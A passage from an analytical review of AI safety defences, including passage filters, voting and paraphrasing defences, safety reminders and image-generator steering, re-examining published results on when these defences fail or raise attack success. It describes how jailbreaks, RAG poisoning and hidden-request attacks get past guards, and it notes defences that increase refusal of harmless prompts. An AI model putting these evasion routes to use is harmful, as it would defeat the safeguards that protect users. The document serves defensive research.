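| Posing as community content | 15 | 58.9% | 48.9% | 23.3% |
| False signs of freshness | 73 | 59.4% | 54.8% | 28.1% |
| Fake authority | 222 | 55.6% | 54.7% | 27.8% |
| Fake citations | 143 | 55.4% | 54.2% | 29.6% |
| Structured formatting | 36 | 52.8% | 52.3% | 41.2% |
| Fabricated reviews | 13 | 62.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Multi-hop rewriting | 101 | 57.1% | 58.3% | 30.7% |
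| Undermining true alternatives | 220 | 55.9% | 54.2% | 26.6% |

Multi-hop rewriting is the only category in which attack success rose with Granite Guardian, and the paper treats this as consistent with amplification. The rise is 1.2 points over 303 answers (101 queries on three models), or about four extra full successes. That is far too few to establish an effect, especially for the highest of eight results.

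The categories also overlap. The query counts add up to 823, so the average query belongs to more than three categories. A query that combines multi-hop rewriting with fake authority counts fully towards both, and the table can't show which technique caused the outcome. Because of this overlap, the category changes do not add up to the overall change, as they would if each attack belonged to only one category.

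Granite Guardian did not raise attack success for structured formatting. C-GEO Guard helped least in this category, but it still reduced attack success by 22% in relative terms. The next smallest relative reduction was 29%, for fabricated reviews, measured on only 13 queries.

### Whether deletion explains the Llama-4 result

The published figures are detailed enough to test the paper's explanation. The calculations that follow are not in *Counter-GEO-Bench* itself.

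The attacked condition contained about 2,780 passages, or around 11 per query. Granite Guardian flagged 0.61% of them, or about 17, so it altered the input for at most about 17 of the 247 queries. But 131 outcomes changed on Llama-4. For at least about 114 of these, the target model received the same passages with and without the guard, so deletion cannot have caused the change.

The 0.61% could conceivably refer only to passages from the rewritten documents. In that case, honest passages would add about 12 queries to the 17, assuming the same rate as in the clean condition. The limit would then be 29 queries, still far below 131.

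If each changed outcome were equally likely to be worse or better, a split at least as uneven as 74 worse and 57 better would occur about one time in six (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.16). The benchmark also included eleven other comparisons between a defence and the baseline, which makes one such result even less surprising.

Neither calculation rules out that deleting passages amplified the attack somewhat. The rise of 2.2 points on Llama-4 equals only 5.5 extra full successes, which changes in 17 queries could produce. But about 12 passages were also flagged in the clean condition, so perhaps a dozen of the 17 passages were legitimate, and deleting those could have helped the attacker only if they contradicted the false claim. A passage filter also runs before the target model, so it presumably deleted the same passages for all three models, yet attack success fell on the other two.

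Chance does not fully explain the result either. The number of answers at each score on Llama-4 changed in an odd way.

| Run on Llama-4 | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89 | 92 | 66 |
| Granite Guardian | 120 | 41 | 86 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85 | 98 | 64 |

Rerunning the same system should change individual outcomes but leave the totals of full successes, partial successes and failures roughly the same. The totals did stay roughly the same with Llama Guard 3, which deleted slightly more passages than Granite Guardian. With Granite Guardian, partial successes fell by more than half, while full successes and failures both increased. The published counts imply that at most 74 answers became full successes and 43 stopped being full successes. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

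So something besides deletion and ordinary randomness probably differed between the two runs. A judge that used the middle score less often would produce this pattern, and different settings for generating answers might too. The code released with C-GEO Guard writes answers from filtered passages with a different script from the one in the benchmark's undefended pipeline. Using separate scripts could introduce such a difference, but nothing published shows that it did, and the Llama Guard 3 run shows no sign of one.

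Whether Granite Guardian seems to help or hurt depends on how success is defined, because partial successes moved in both directions. Each run had 741 answers in total across the three models.

| Definition of success | No defence | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Full successes only | 239 (32.3%) | 257 (34.7%) |
| Average score | 55.7% | 54.0% |
| Full or partial | 586 (79.1%) | 544 (73.4%) |

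The guard increased the number of full successes but usefully reduced the number of successes of any kind, so whether an evaluator would report that it helped depends on which they counted. Almost all of the increase in full successes came from Llama-4, where they rose by 31. They rose by 1 on Qwen-3.5 and fell by 14 on Gemma-4.

Granite Guardian did little against this kind of manipulation because it almost never acted. The higher score on Llama-4 is not good evidence that the filter amplified attacks, and deletion cannot account for most of the changed outcomes. It remains plausible that deleting honest passages helps attacks succeed, but this experiment barely tested that. A direct test would take the few queries where the filter deleted an honest passage, restore the passage, and compare repeated answers with and without it.

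Outsiders can't easily run that test. The public release, *Counter-GEO-Bench EMNLP Shared Materials*, contains 237 of the 247 distorting rewrites but not the original documents, and it lists no record of which passages each guard deleted. A researcher would have to rebuild the retrieved passages and run Granite Guardian again. There is no known revised version of the paper, and its Hugging Face page had no comments about a week after publication.

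### Filters that discard more passages

Defences built against false documents act much more often than a general safety classifier, so deletion has more chances to do harm. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then asks the target model to resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. They compared the answers to each question with and without the defence, and counted both the attacks it prevented from succeeding and those that failed without the defence but succeeded with it.

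On HotpotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG prevented 20 attack successes and introduced 20, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. This count treats any response that contains the attacker's wrong answer as a success, even if the response rejects that answer. Dahal and Xiong read the responses with and without TrustRAG for all 40 changed cases, and confirmed 16 of the prevented successes but only 6 of the introduced ones. In the other 14 introduced cases, the response with TrustRAG mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

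TrustRAG therefore did not amplify the attack overall. A judge model classified 35 answers as real endorsements of the false claim without the defence and 11 with it, and marked a further 9 and 10 answers, respectively, as uncertain. Deletion could have caused the 6 introduced successes by sometimes removing the wrong passage, but the conflict-resolution step could also have caused them, and the experiment does not separate the two.

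With five planted passages, TrustRAG prevented 65 successful attacks and introduced one. The attack succeeded on 96 of the 100 questions without the defence, so TrustRAG could have introduced at most four. The low count therefore does not show that the filter makes fewer mistakes when there are more false passages.

Mohanty and colleagues report a rise in the overall attack success rate. Their defence screens documents when they enter the collection, drops retrieved passages that score low for trustworthiness, then takes a vote among three language models. It lowered the success of the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%, almost entirely through the initial screening. They then reformatted the planted documents so that all of them passed the screening, which left the other two stages to stop the attack.

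| Question set | No defence | Full defence, after attackers evade screening |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 86% | 85% |

Such a filter can favour the attacker because the trust score partly depends on how well a passage agrees with the other retrieved passages. Planted passages repeat the same claim, so they agree with each other. Once there are enough of them, the honest passages look like outliers and the agreement score ranks them below the false ones. Mohanty and colleagues expected this reversal when half the passages were false. It happened at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on a third collection, MS MARCO. Past that point, f can exceed d in the odds rule.

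Deletion may not be the whole reason for the six-point rise on Natural Questions, which the paper describes as seven points. The undefended system used one language model, while the defended system used a panel of three, so the answering models changed along with the passages. The success rates varied little over three runs (standard deviations of 2.5 and 0.8 points), but every run used the same 100 questions, so the runs don't show whether the result would hold for others. Attack success did not rise on HotpotQA, although at 86% it had less room to.

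The panel's vote gave little protection because all three models read the same passages. Their agreement reached 0.96 while attack success was close to 99%. Mohanty and colleagues contrast this with RobustRAG, a defence that has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a false passage cannot influence how the model reads the others.

Dahal and Xiong found a similar weakness in detectors that compare the passages' retrieval scores. On HotpotQA, two such detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of 96 that used five, probably because a set of mostly planted passages looks uniform. These detectors made the system decline to answer instead of deleting passages, so when they failed, the attacker was no better off than without them. A filter that deletes passages based on the same kind of comparison could fail worse,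 by keeping the planted majority and discarding the genuine passages.

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), which studies documents planted to make a RAG system refuse to answer, also reports that some attack success rates were higher with defences than without. It suggests that filters may have removed legitimate evidence while keeping the planted document.

### Retrieval and reranking as filters

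Retrievers and rerankers also determine which documents the target model sees, so they affect attack success even though they are not installed as defences. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks meant to make an AI shopping assistant recommend a chosen product. Earlier studies had usually given the manipulated document directly to the target model. This study put it back in the product collection, so it had to get through retrieval and reranking first.

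The change in how often the product appeared in the final recommendations varied widely between attacks. The table shows results for four of the seven attacks, for documents that started in tenth place, with two retrievers, one that matches words and one that matches meaning.

| Attack | Word matching: placed directly | Word matching: full pipeline | Meaning matching: placed directly | Meaning matching: full pipeline |
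|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to override the task | 41.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% | 17.5% |
| TAP, adapted to product ranking | 57.0% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 41.0% |
| Model-written review | 51.5% | 46.5% | 58.5% | 47.0% |
| Model-written reasoning | 44.5% | 48.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% |

On average, retrieval removed about a fifth of the manipulated documents. It removed around 40% of those with a fixed override instruction, because the added text diluted the words that had made the document relevant. Model-written reasoning was the only one of the seven attacks that succeeded more often in the full pipeline with both retrievers. Its text contains the user's query several times, which makes retrievers rank it higher.

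The retriever lowers the success of most attacks but raises that of another. This shows how a filter that judges relevance can favour an attack category designed to look relevant. It isn't a case of a defence amplifying an attack, though, because search needs a retriever anyway and the comparison is with an artificial test that skips it.

When Yin and colleagues held the retrieved set of ten documents fixed and added only a reranker, attack success rose by 16.5 points on average, because the manipulation also worked on the reranker, which moved the attack documents up. Keeping only the top five reranked documents, and so deleting the other five, then lowered success by 4.6 points on average. The effect of this deletion depended on how high each attack's document tended to rank. It lowered TAP's success by 17 points but barely affected the override instruction, which nearly always reached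 the top five. All of these tests used Qwen3-8B as both reranker and target model, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other systems.

In the same study, Yin and colleagues tested guards on the manipulated documents. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detected the override instructions well but missed almost all of the model-written reviews and reasoning, which were the most effective attacks in the full pipeline. After they trained it further on examples from 104 queries, it detected all seven kinds of attack.

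In a realistic mix with about nine clean documents for each manipulated one, roughly 29% of the documents that the retrained guard flagged were clean. This share mostly reflects how many clean documents there were, and doesn't by itself show that the deletions were harmful. The published averages imply that the guard caught about 95% of manipulated documents and flagged about 4% of clean ones, which gives an odds multiplier near 0.05. A new style of attack that the guard missed would still benefit from the loss of those clean documents, so the filter could raise attack success in that category.

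### Defences that keep the conflicting evidence

A system can also keep every passage and ask the target model to weigh them more carefully. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 600 shopping cases with 22 kinds of manipulation and about 20 candidate products per case. In each case, they rewrote one seller's document to promote a flawed product and left the other sources truthful.

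On Gemma 4 31B, the flawed product reached the top three recommendations in 3.4% of cases after a truthful rewrite and in about 75% to 81% after the realistic manipulations. One misleading document among many truthful ones was usually enough to get the product recommended, although many of the truthful documents described different products and did not contradict it. This is another reason to treat the ratio of passages as only a rough guide to a target model's output.

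A short instruction to treat sources as evidence and not assume unsupported claims were true reduced the flawed product's top-three appearances by up to 15.1%. A structured evidence check worked better, reducing them by up to 39.2%. The model had to list the important claims about each product and mark whether the sources supported, failed to support or conflicted with them. Neither approach brought recommendations back to their unmanipulated level.

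Cautionary instructions do not always help. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction warning the target model about unreliable evidence, endorsement of the planted wrong answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, with one planted passage in each case.

Wen and colleagues did not combine their evidence check with a guard that deletes passages. Such a guard could interfere with the check, which can mark a claim as disputed only if a passage that disputes it remains. A guard that labelled suspicious passages instead of deleting them would avoid this conflict but leave the false text in the target model's input.

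## Defences that rewrite the prompt or vote over several copies

Some defences change the wording of the prompt instead of only deleting passages from the input. Many of them make several altered copies, get an answer to each and take a vote. Both the altering and the voting can raise attack success. An altered prompt may work better for the attacker than the original, and if an attack usually works, voting makes it more reliable.

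### How SmoothLLM works

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, SmoothLLM. It mainly targeted attacks that append a string of odd characters to a harmful request. One such attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to search for a string that works. These strings were fragile, and with some kinds of random change, altering 10% of the characters brought attack success below 1%.

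SmoothLLM has five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change some of the characters in each.
2. Get the target model's answer to every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer as harmful or harmless.
4. Take the majority label, with a tie counting as harmless.
5. Return one of the answers that has the majority label.

If the judge finds most of the answers harmful, SmoothLLM's last step returns a harmful one. An operator who trusted the judge could return a refusal instead, and with a perfect judge the attack would then never succeed. The published method relies on the character changes to make most of the answers harmless.

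### When voting helps the attacker

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds on one altered copy. With ten copies, a harmful majority needs at least six successes, so the defended success rate is

sum over t from 6 to 10 of C(10, t) × p^t × (1 − p)^(10 − t),

where C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of ten.

| Success chance on one copy | Success chance after the vote |
|---|---|
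| 0.10 | below 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.998 |

Voting protects the user, often very well, below a break-even point of about 0.58. Above that point it helps the attacker, because the majority outvotes the occasional refusals that would have stopped a single attempt.

The right-hand figure is never more than 1.23 times the left-hand one, so voting over ten unaltered copies can't by itself explain a rise in a category's success rate of more than 23% of its original value. For example, it could raise a rate of 24% to at most about 30%.

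The character changes can themselves raise attack success, because they alter p, the chance that the attack succeeds on a single copy. An attack that succeeds 50% of the time on the original prompt drops to 17% after the vote if p is 40% on the altered copies, but rises to 63% if p is 60%. Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for SmoothLLM by assuming that an attack fails once a fixed number of its characters have changed. That assumption is reasonable for a string of odd characters, but less so for a role-play scenario, which keeps its meaning despite a few misspellings.

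The vote also depends on the judge inside the defence. If that judge fails to flag any harmful answers, every vote is "harmless" and the system returns one of the ten answers at random. Attack success then equals p, as it would without the vote.

### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested what happens when these assumptions fail. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open models with and without five defences. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked some of its labels.

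The audit covered two voting defences besides SmoothLLM, which votes over ten copies. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the words, has the model fill in the gaps, and votes over seven versions. Semantic Smoothing votes over seven paraphrases, summaries or similar rewrites. The remaining two defences only block prompts. Erase-and-Check removes text from the end of the prompt a little at a time and blocks the prompt if a safety filter flags any shortened version. The perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable.

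| Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-Denoised | Semantic | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% | 20% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% | 43% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
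| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 13.16% | 11.53% |

No mean moved by more than 2.7 points, but some individual rates moved much further, in both directions. Eleven of the 30 model-defence pairs had higher attack success than the same model without a defence. Self-Denoised Smoothing had the lowest mean only because it halved Granite's rate, while Phi-4's rate rose by 12 points. Its figures exclude the 43 of 600 conversations that ended in errors.

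The audit reports an attack success rate of 42.10% for a sixth defence, a conversation monitor, and lists this as a rise of 28.8 points. But the attacks on the monitor ran over four turns and the undefended attacks over one, so the difference doesn't measure the monitor's effect.

Pratap and colleagues attribute the rise in attack success on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM to the model's refusal training. In their view, character noise preserves the meaning of a request but makes the text look less like the requests the model learned to refuse. This may be enough to stop a borderline model from refusing, though not one that refuses firmly. If they are right, more noise should raise attack success on Phi-4 further, but they did not test this. They explain the results of the other two voting defences similarly. A model that fills the gaps in a role-play prompt will tend to restore the role-play, and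 a paraphrase may use wording that the target model never learned to refuse.

The voting calculation is consistent with part of this account. Voting alone could have raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to about 30%. If the true rate was 38%, the altered copies must have succeeded more often than the original prompts.

### Whether the rises are real

Pratap and colleagues give p ≈ 0.03 for Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38%, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. A simple correction for the 30 model-defence pairs lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0017, so the rise is no longer significant. Their test also does not account for both runs using the same prompts. A test on matched prompts could give a lower p-value, but it would meet the corrected threshold only if at most two prompts had changed from success to failure. The audit does not report how many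 did.

Of the eleven rises, only DeepSeek-R1's under Erase-and-Check, from 0% to 11%, is significant after the same correction (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0007). But Erase-and-Check only blocks prompts, so it could not have caused a rise if it worked as described. Something else probably differed between the runs, and the defence may also not have worked as described. Pratap and colleagues count 91 successful jailbreaks among 283 records in which every shortened version was unsafe, although a single flagged version should have blocked the prompt.

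The perplexity filter raises the same doubt. Its perplexity test flagged none of the 3,000 records, yet the attack success rate on Gemma rose from 0% to 5%. A second rule, based on token ratios, filtered 803 records, which might explain why the rate fell on Phi-4 but can't explain the rise on Gemma.

The audit didn't repeat its baseline run, so the size of these unexplained differences is unknown. If they can reach 11 points on a model that had refused everything, they could also account for much of the 14-point rise on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues attribute that rise to the defence, which is plausible, but their data can't establish it.

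### Jailbreaks and plain requests in a wider test

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 defences in a survey of jailbreaks against AI agents. They ran nine attacks on an agent that used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write its answers, with 50 harmful requests per attack. The table shows the results for SmoothLLM and a defence that paraphrases the prompt.

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase |
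|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (automated prompt search) | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| CodeChameleon (request encrypted inside a coding task) | 62% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepInception (layers of fiction) | 42% | 6% | 0% |
| TAP (repeated revision, with several branches) | 40% | 26% | 2% |
| Cipher | 40% | 6% | 2% |
| PAIR (repeated revision) | 22% | 20% | 2% |
| Jailbroken | 22% | 12% | 0% |
| ICA | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG (appended string) | 0% | 2% | 0% |
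| Average | 34% | 20% | 0.67% |

SmoothLLM raised attack success only against GCG, the attack it was designed to stop, and the rise was one extra success in 50 attempts. Of the 144 results from testing 16 defences against nine attacks, four were above the undefended rate. The largest rise was 6 percentage points, or three extra successes, and came from Erase-and-Check.

Paraphrasing worked far better here than Semantic Smoothing did in the audit, even against AutoDAN, which also writes fluent prompts. Paraphrasing can therefore stop some fluent jailbreaks, but the two studies used different prompts, models and judges, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference in results.

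The results were worse for harmful requests with no jailbreak added. Mia and colleagues used 200 such requests from XSTest, a test set that also contains 250 harmless prompts.

| | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, Qwen3.5-4B | 3.67% | 11.46% | 10.44% |
| Harmful requests answered, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.51% | 8.00% | 6.50% |
| Harmless requests refused, Qwen3.5-4B | 2.4% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
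| Harmless requests refused, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 10.0% | 33.2% |

Both defences made both models answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones. Voting cannot explain the extra harmful answers, since it should push success rates this low almost to zero. The altered copies must have drawn harmful answers more often than the originals, or the judge inside the defence must have failed, or both. The first possibility would fit Pratap and colleagues' explanation for Phi-4, because a misspelled or reworded request may no longer resemble those a model learned to refuse.

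The counts are small. On Qwen, the published rates correspond to 7 harmful answers out of 191 without a defence, 22 out of 192 with SmoothLLM and 19 out of 182 with paraphrasing. The denominators differ because the scoring left out some answers, but this can't explain the rises. Even if all nine answers missing from the undefended run had been harmful, its total would have been 16, still lower than with either defence. In a two-proportion test, SmoothLLM's rise has p ≈ 0.004 on Qwen and 0.014 on Llama. With 16 defences tested on two models, neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing, though finding the rise on two very different models is some further evidence that it is real.

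In the same test, attack success rose much more with PARDEN, which treats a model's failure to repeat its own answer as a warning sign. It went from 3.67% to 44.33% on Qwen but barely changed on Llama. The rise on Qwen is probably an artefact. With PARDEN, Qwen's answers to harmless prompts scored only 9% for utility, compared with 76% for the undefended model, so a faulty implementation is a more likely cause than a real weakening of the model's refusals.

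### How a rewrite can make an attack readable

Some attacks hide a request in a code or an unusual notation. For these to succeed, the target model has to understand the hidden request and then comply with it, so

attack success = chance of understanding × chance of complying once understood.

A rewrite that states the request plainly makes the model more likely to understand it but usually less likely to comply once it does, because models refuse plain harmful requests more often. For example, if a hypothetical model understands 5% of encoded requests and complies with 80% of those, the attack succeeds 4% of the time. If the defence decodes the prompt first, the model might understand 95% of requests and comply with 10% of those, which would raise the success rate to 9.5%. The success rate can rise most for attacks that the target model is too weak to read, particularly if a more capable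 model does the rewriting.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Blind, Not Weak*. They hid 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, five as text and six as images, and sent them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both. The defences they tested included a version of Semantic Smoothing in which a separate model summarises the prompt's text and leaves any image unchanged.

| How the attack hides the request | No defence | Semantic Smoothing, 5 copies | Semantic Smoothing, 10 copies |
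|---|---|---|---|
| Code-completion task | 59% | 2% | 5% |
| Set theory | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Distraction grid (image) | 34% | 51% | 48% |
| Formal logic | 26% | 42% | 35% |
| Base64, a standard text encoding | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Average of all eleven attacks | 26.7% | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| Average without the code-completion task | 23.5% | 25.6% | 23.7% |

The defence lowered average attack success only because it nearly eliminated one attack, which hid a request in a program. A summary of the program can't be run, so the target model discussed the code instead of assembling the request. Across the other ten attacks, average success was slightly higher with five copies than with no defence, and about the same with ten copies.

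The Base64 result would make sense if the summarising model decoded the requests and passed them on in plain text. Qwen2.5-VL apparently could not read the encoding itself, since it decoded none of the 100 requests when asked, and the attack succeeded 0% or 1% of the time in all eleven other conditions that Zhang and colleagues list for this model, including the undefended one. They suggest a different explanation, without claiming to have confirmed it, which is that the defence tries five phrasings and so the vote can find a success that a single attempt would miss. But if the model can't read Base64, rewording the text around it should not produce a harmful majority. Checking whether the summaries contained the decoded requests would settle the question.

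The distraction grid attack scatters parts of the request among harmless questions in an image. The defence rewrites only the accompanying text, which contains almost nothing about the request, so readability can't explain the rise in attack success. A shorter instruction may have made the model more likely to answer the questions in the grid.

The rise in attack success is fairly well supported. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack with four guards that read only text and so could not see the request. These runs were close to repeat baselines, and their success rates were 35% to 37%, well below the 51% and 48% with Semantic Smoothing. The study used settings that always pick the model's most likely next word, so five identical copies should get essentially the same answer. Voting alone would therefore change little, and the rewritten instructions must have had an effect. However, all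 the runs used the same 100 requests, so the result might not hold for others.

### When only the guard reads the rewrite

A defence can avoid the readability problem by showing the rewrite only to the guard. Zhang and colleagues built a preprocessor that does this, which they call an "amplifier", meaning that it strengthens the guard, not the attack. The target model transcribes any text in the image and restates the hidden request in plain language. A guard model then reads the restatement, and if it finds no problem, the target answers the original prompt.

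The target model never sees the rewritten prompt, so the guard and preprocessor together can only block prompts and cannot raise attack success above the undefended rate. But adding a preprocessor can still make an existing guard miss attacks it would have blocked, as happened with the code-completion attack.

| Defence on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Code-completion prompts blocked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
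| None | 0% | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 with preprocessor | 21% | 49% |

Llama Guard 3 blocked nearly all of these prompts in their original form. The restated versions described a harmless programming task and left out the request hidden in the code, so the guard let most of them through. The 47-point rise is far too large to be chance, and the fall in the blocking rate explains it.

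Whether this counts as amplification depends on which component is being tested. The full system lowered attack success by 10 points compared with no defence. But for an operator who already runs Llama Guard 3 and is deciding whether to add the preprocessor, the relevant baseline is the guard alone, and against that baseline the preprocessor amplified the attack.

The preprocessor weakened other guards less, because they had blocked fewer of these prompts without it. On average across five guards and two target models, it raised the code-completion attack's success rate from 36% to 52% but lowered the rates of nine of the other ten attacks. The distraction grid's rate, for example, fell from 43% to 22%.

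Having the guard read both the restatement and the text before it was decoded mostly fixes the problem. Average success for the code-completion attack fell to 32%, slightly below the rate with the guard alone. The second check also leads to more refusals of harmless prompts. On a set chosen to sound harmful, it raised the refusal rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 33% to 36% with Llama Guard 3, and from 62% to 83% with WildGuard.

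## Safety instructions, safety guidance and defensive training that backfire

A developer can also leave the attacker's text unchanged and alter how the target model responds to it. The easiest way is to add safety text around the request. In image generators, the developer can steer the image while the model produces it, and anyone with access to a model's weights can train it to resist attacks. The proof that a blocking-only guard cannot raise attack success does not apply to any of these defences, because the target model still answers the attack and may answer it differently.

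### Safety examples and reminders

In-context defence places a few examples before the user's request, each showing a harmful request and a refusal. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tested it with two examples on three models, using 100 harmful requests per attack. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. Each cell below gives the attack success rate without the examples and then with them.

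| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated revision) | 88% → 91% | 99% → 100% | 98% → 94% |
| DeepInception (layers of fiction) | 49% → 20% | 63% → 68% | 86% → 58% |
| Adaptive Attack (template plus optimised string) | 90% → 91% | 99% → 98% | 63% → 12% |
| Prefilling (attacker supplies the start of the answer) | 41% → 32% | 56% → 51% | not tested |
| Harmful fine-tuning (attacker first trains the model) | 71% → 72% | 70% → 73% | not tested |

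Six of the thirteen rates rose by one to five points. Yeo and colleagues note that the examples sometimes increased harmfulness, but they don't explain why. They argue that defences of this type mainly target openly harmful requests. That would explain why the examples fail against disguised requests, but not why they would help an attacker.

The rises are too small to establish that the examples made the attacks more successful. PAIR and Adaptive Attack search for new prompts in every condition, so the runs with and without the examples contained different attacks. DeepInception uses a fixed template, and the models always chose their most likely next word, so randomness in the answers can't explain its five-point rise on Qwen. But although a few more answers reached the top harmfulness score, the average for that attack was 8.3 with and without the examples.

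GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the three models, showed no rise. This is weak evidence about current systems, since all three models date from 2024 or early 2025. The examples also lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GPQA, a set of science questions, by 27 points.

In the same tests, a safety reminder placed around the request lowered all thirteen attack success rates. It cut DeepInception's success on Llama from 49% to 5%, but Adaptive Attack's success on Qwen only from 99% to 96%. In newer tests by Luo and colleagues, a reminder also lowered attack success on all eight models. The large rise that Dahal and Xiong found came from a different kind of instruction, a warning about unreliable evidence in retrieved documents.

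Safety reminders may be less dependable on very small models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions. The paper classes safety reminders as prompt-level defences, which worked inconsistently across models and attacks.

One of these models, MobileLLaMA-1.4B-Chat, gave harmful answers to 77% of plain harmful requests without a defence. Its rate was only 30% under Crescendo, an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several turns. The study attributes such low rates to small models losing track of what the attacker wants, not to better safety. A reminder probably does little for a model like this, which has learned to refuse few requests and follows complex instructions poorly.

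In a single run of this test, one question accounts for 1.4 percentage points, so a rise of a point or two in the MobileLLaMA family would not show that a reminder had helped the attacker.

### Interventions in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some defences try to make them use it to consider whether a request is safe. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) evaluated three such defences that act at run time and six that train the model. The run-time methods either changed little or lowered attack success by making the model refuse more often, including on harmless prompts. The training methods caused larger shifts towards refusing too much. These overall results show a drawback for ordinary users, but no amplification of attacks.

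One reason for the limited benefit may be that the models largely settle on refusing or complying before they write any reasoning. For each of four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B), Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. They also cut the reasoning off at various points and generated several final answers from each. After the first 20% of the reasoning, answers generated from the same partial reasoning nearly always agreed on whether to refuse.

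Reasoning can make a model more likely to comply with harmful prompts. When Ri and colleagues compared each model's answers with reasoning switched on and off, at most 30% of prompts changed between refusal and compliance. GPT-OSS-20B shifted towards refusal, while the other three models shifted towards compliance on both harmful and harmless prompts. Each result was the majority over 32 answers, so randomness in single answers explains little of these shifts. An operator who switched on reasoning in one of those three models as a safety measure could therefore raise attack success. Most systems, though, use reasoning to improve answers generally, not as a defence.

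### Steering an image generator away from harmful content

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the user's prompt and once without it. The difference between the two predictions gives a direction that moves the picture towards the prompt:

g(prompt) = noise predicted with the prompt − noise predicted without it.

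The safety method Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) makes the same calculation with a list of harmful keywords in place of the prompt. This gives a direction towards harmful pictures, and SLD steers away from it. The standard list covers seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content, but SLD combines them into a single direction.

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, show that this can weaken the defence, because the directions for different categories often disagree. Simple geometry gives the size of the problem. Take two directions of length 1 with an angle θ between them. Their average has a component of

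(1 + cos θ) / 2

along each of them. At 90 degrees, half of the push against each harm remains. At 120 degrees a quarter remains, and at 180 degrees the two cancel completely.

Steering away from the wrong category can be worse than not steering at all. If θ is the angle between the directions for two harms, moving the picture one unit away from the first harm changes its position along the second direction by −cos θ. When θ is above 90 degrees, this change is positive, so steering away from one harm steers towards the other. This geometry is only approximate for SLD, which combines the keywords as text before it calculates a direction.

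Xiang and colleagues measured both effects on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. They used automatic classifiers to label harmful pictures.

| Categories that SLD steers away from | Harmful pictures, sexual prompts | Harmful pictures, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no guidance) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
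| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On sexual prompts, the harmful rate rises from 3.2% when guidance uses the sexual-content direction alone to 5.8% with two categories and 48.8% with all seven. Adding categories makes the defence much weaker, but even with all seven the rate stays below the 67.2% seen with no guidance, so the defence does not amplify the attack.

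As with the preprocessor added to Llama Guard 3, the conclusion depends on whether the baseline is an existing defence. If an operator already steers away from only sexual content, adding the other six categories makes sexual prompts about fifteen times as likely to produce a harmful picture. It also cuts the rate for violent prompts from 26.4% to 13.6%.

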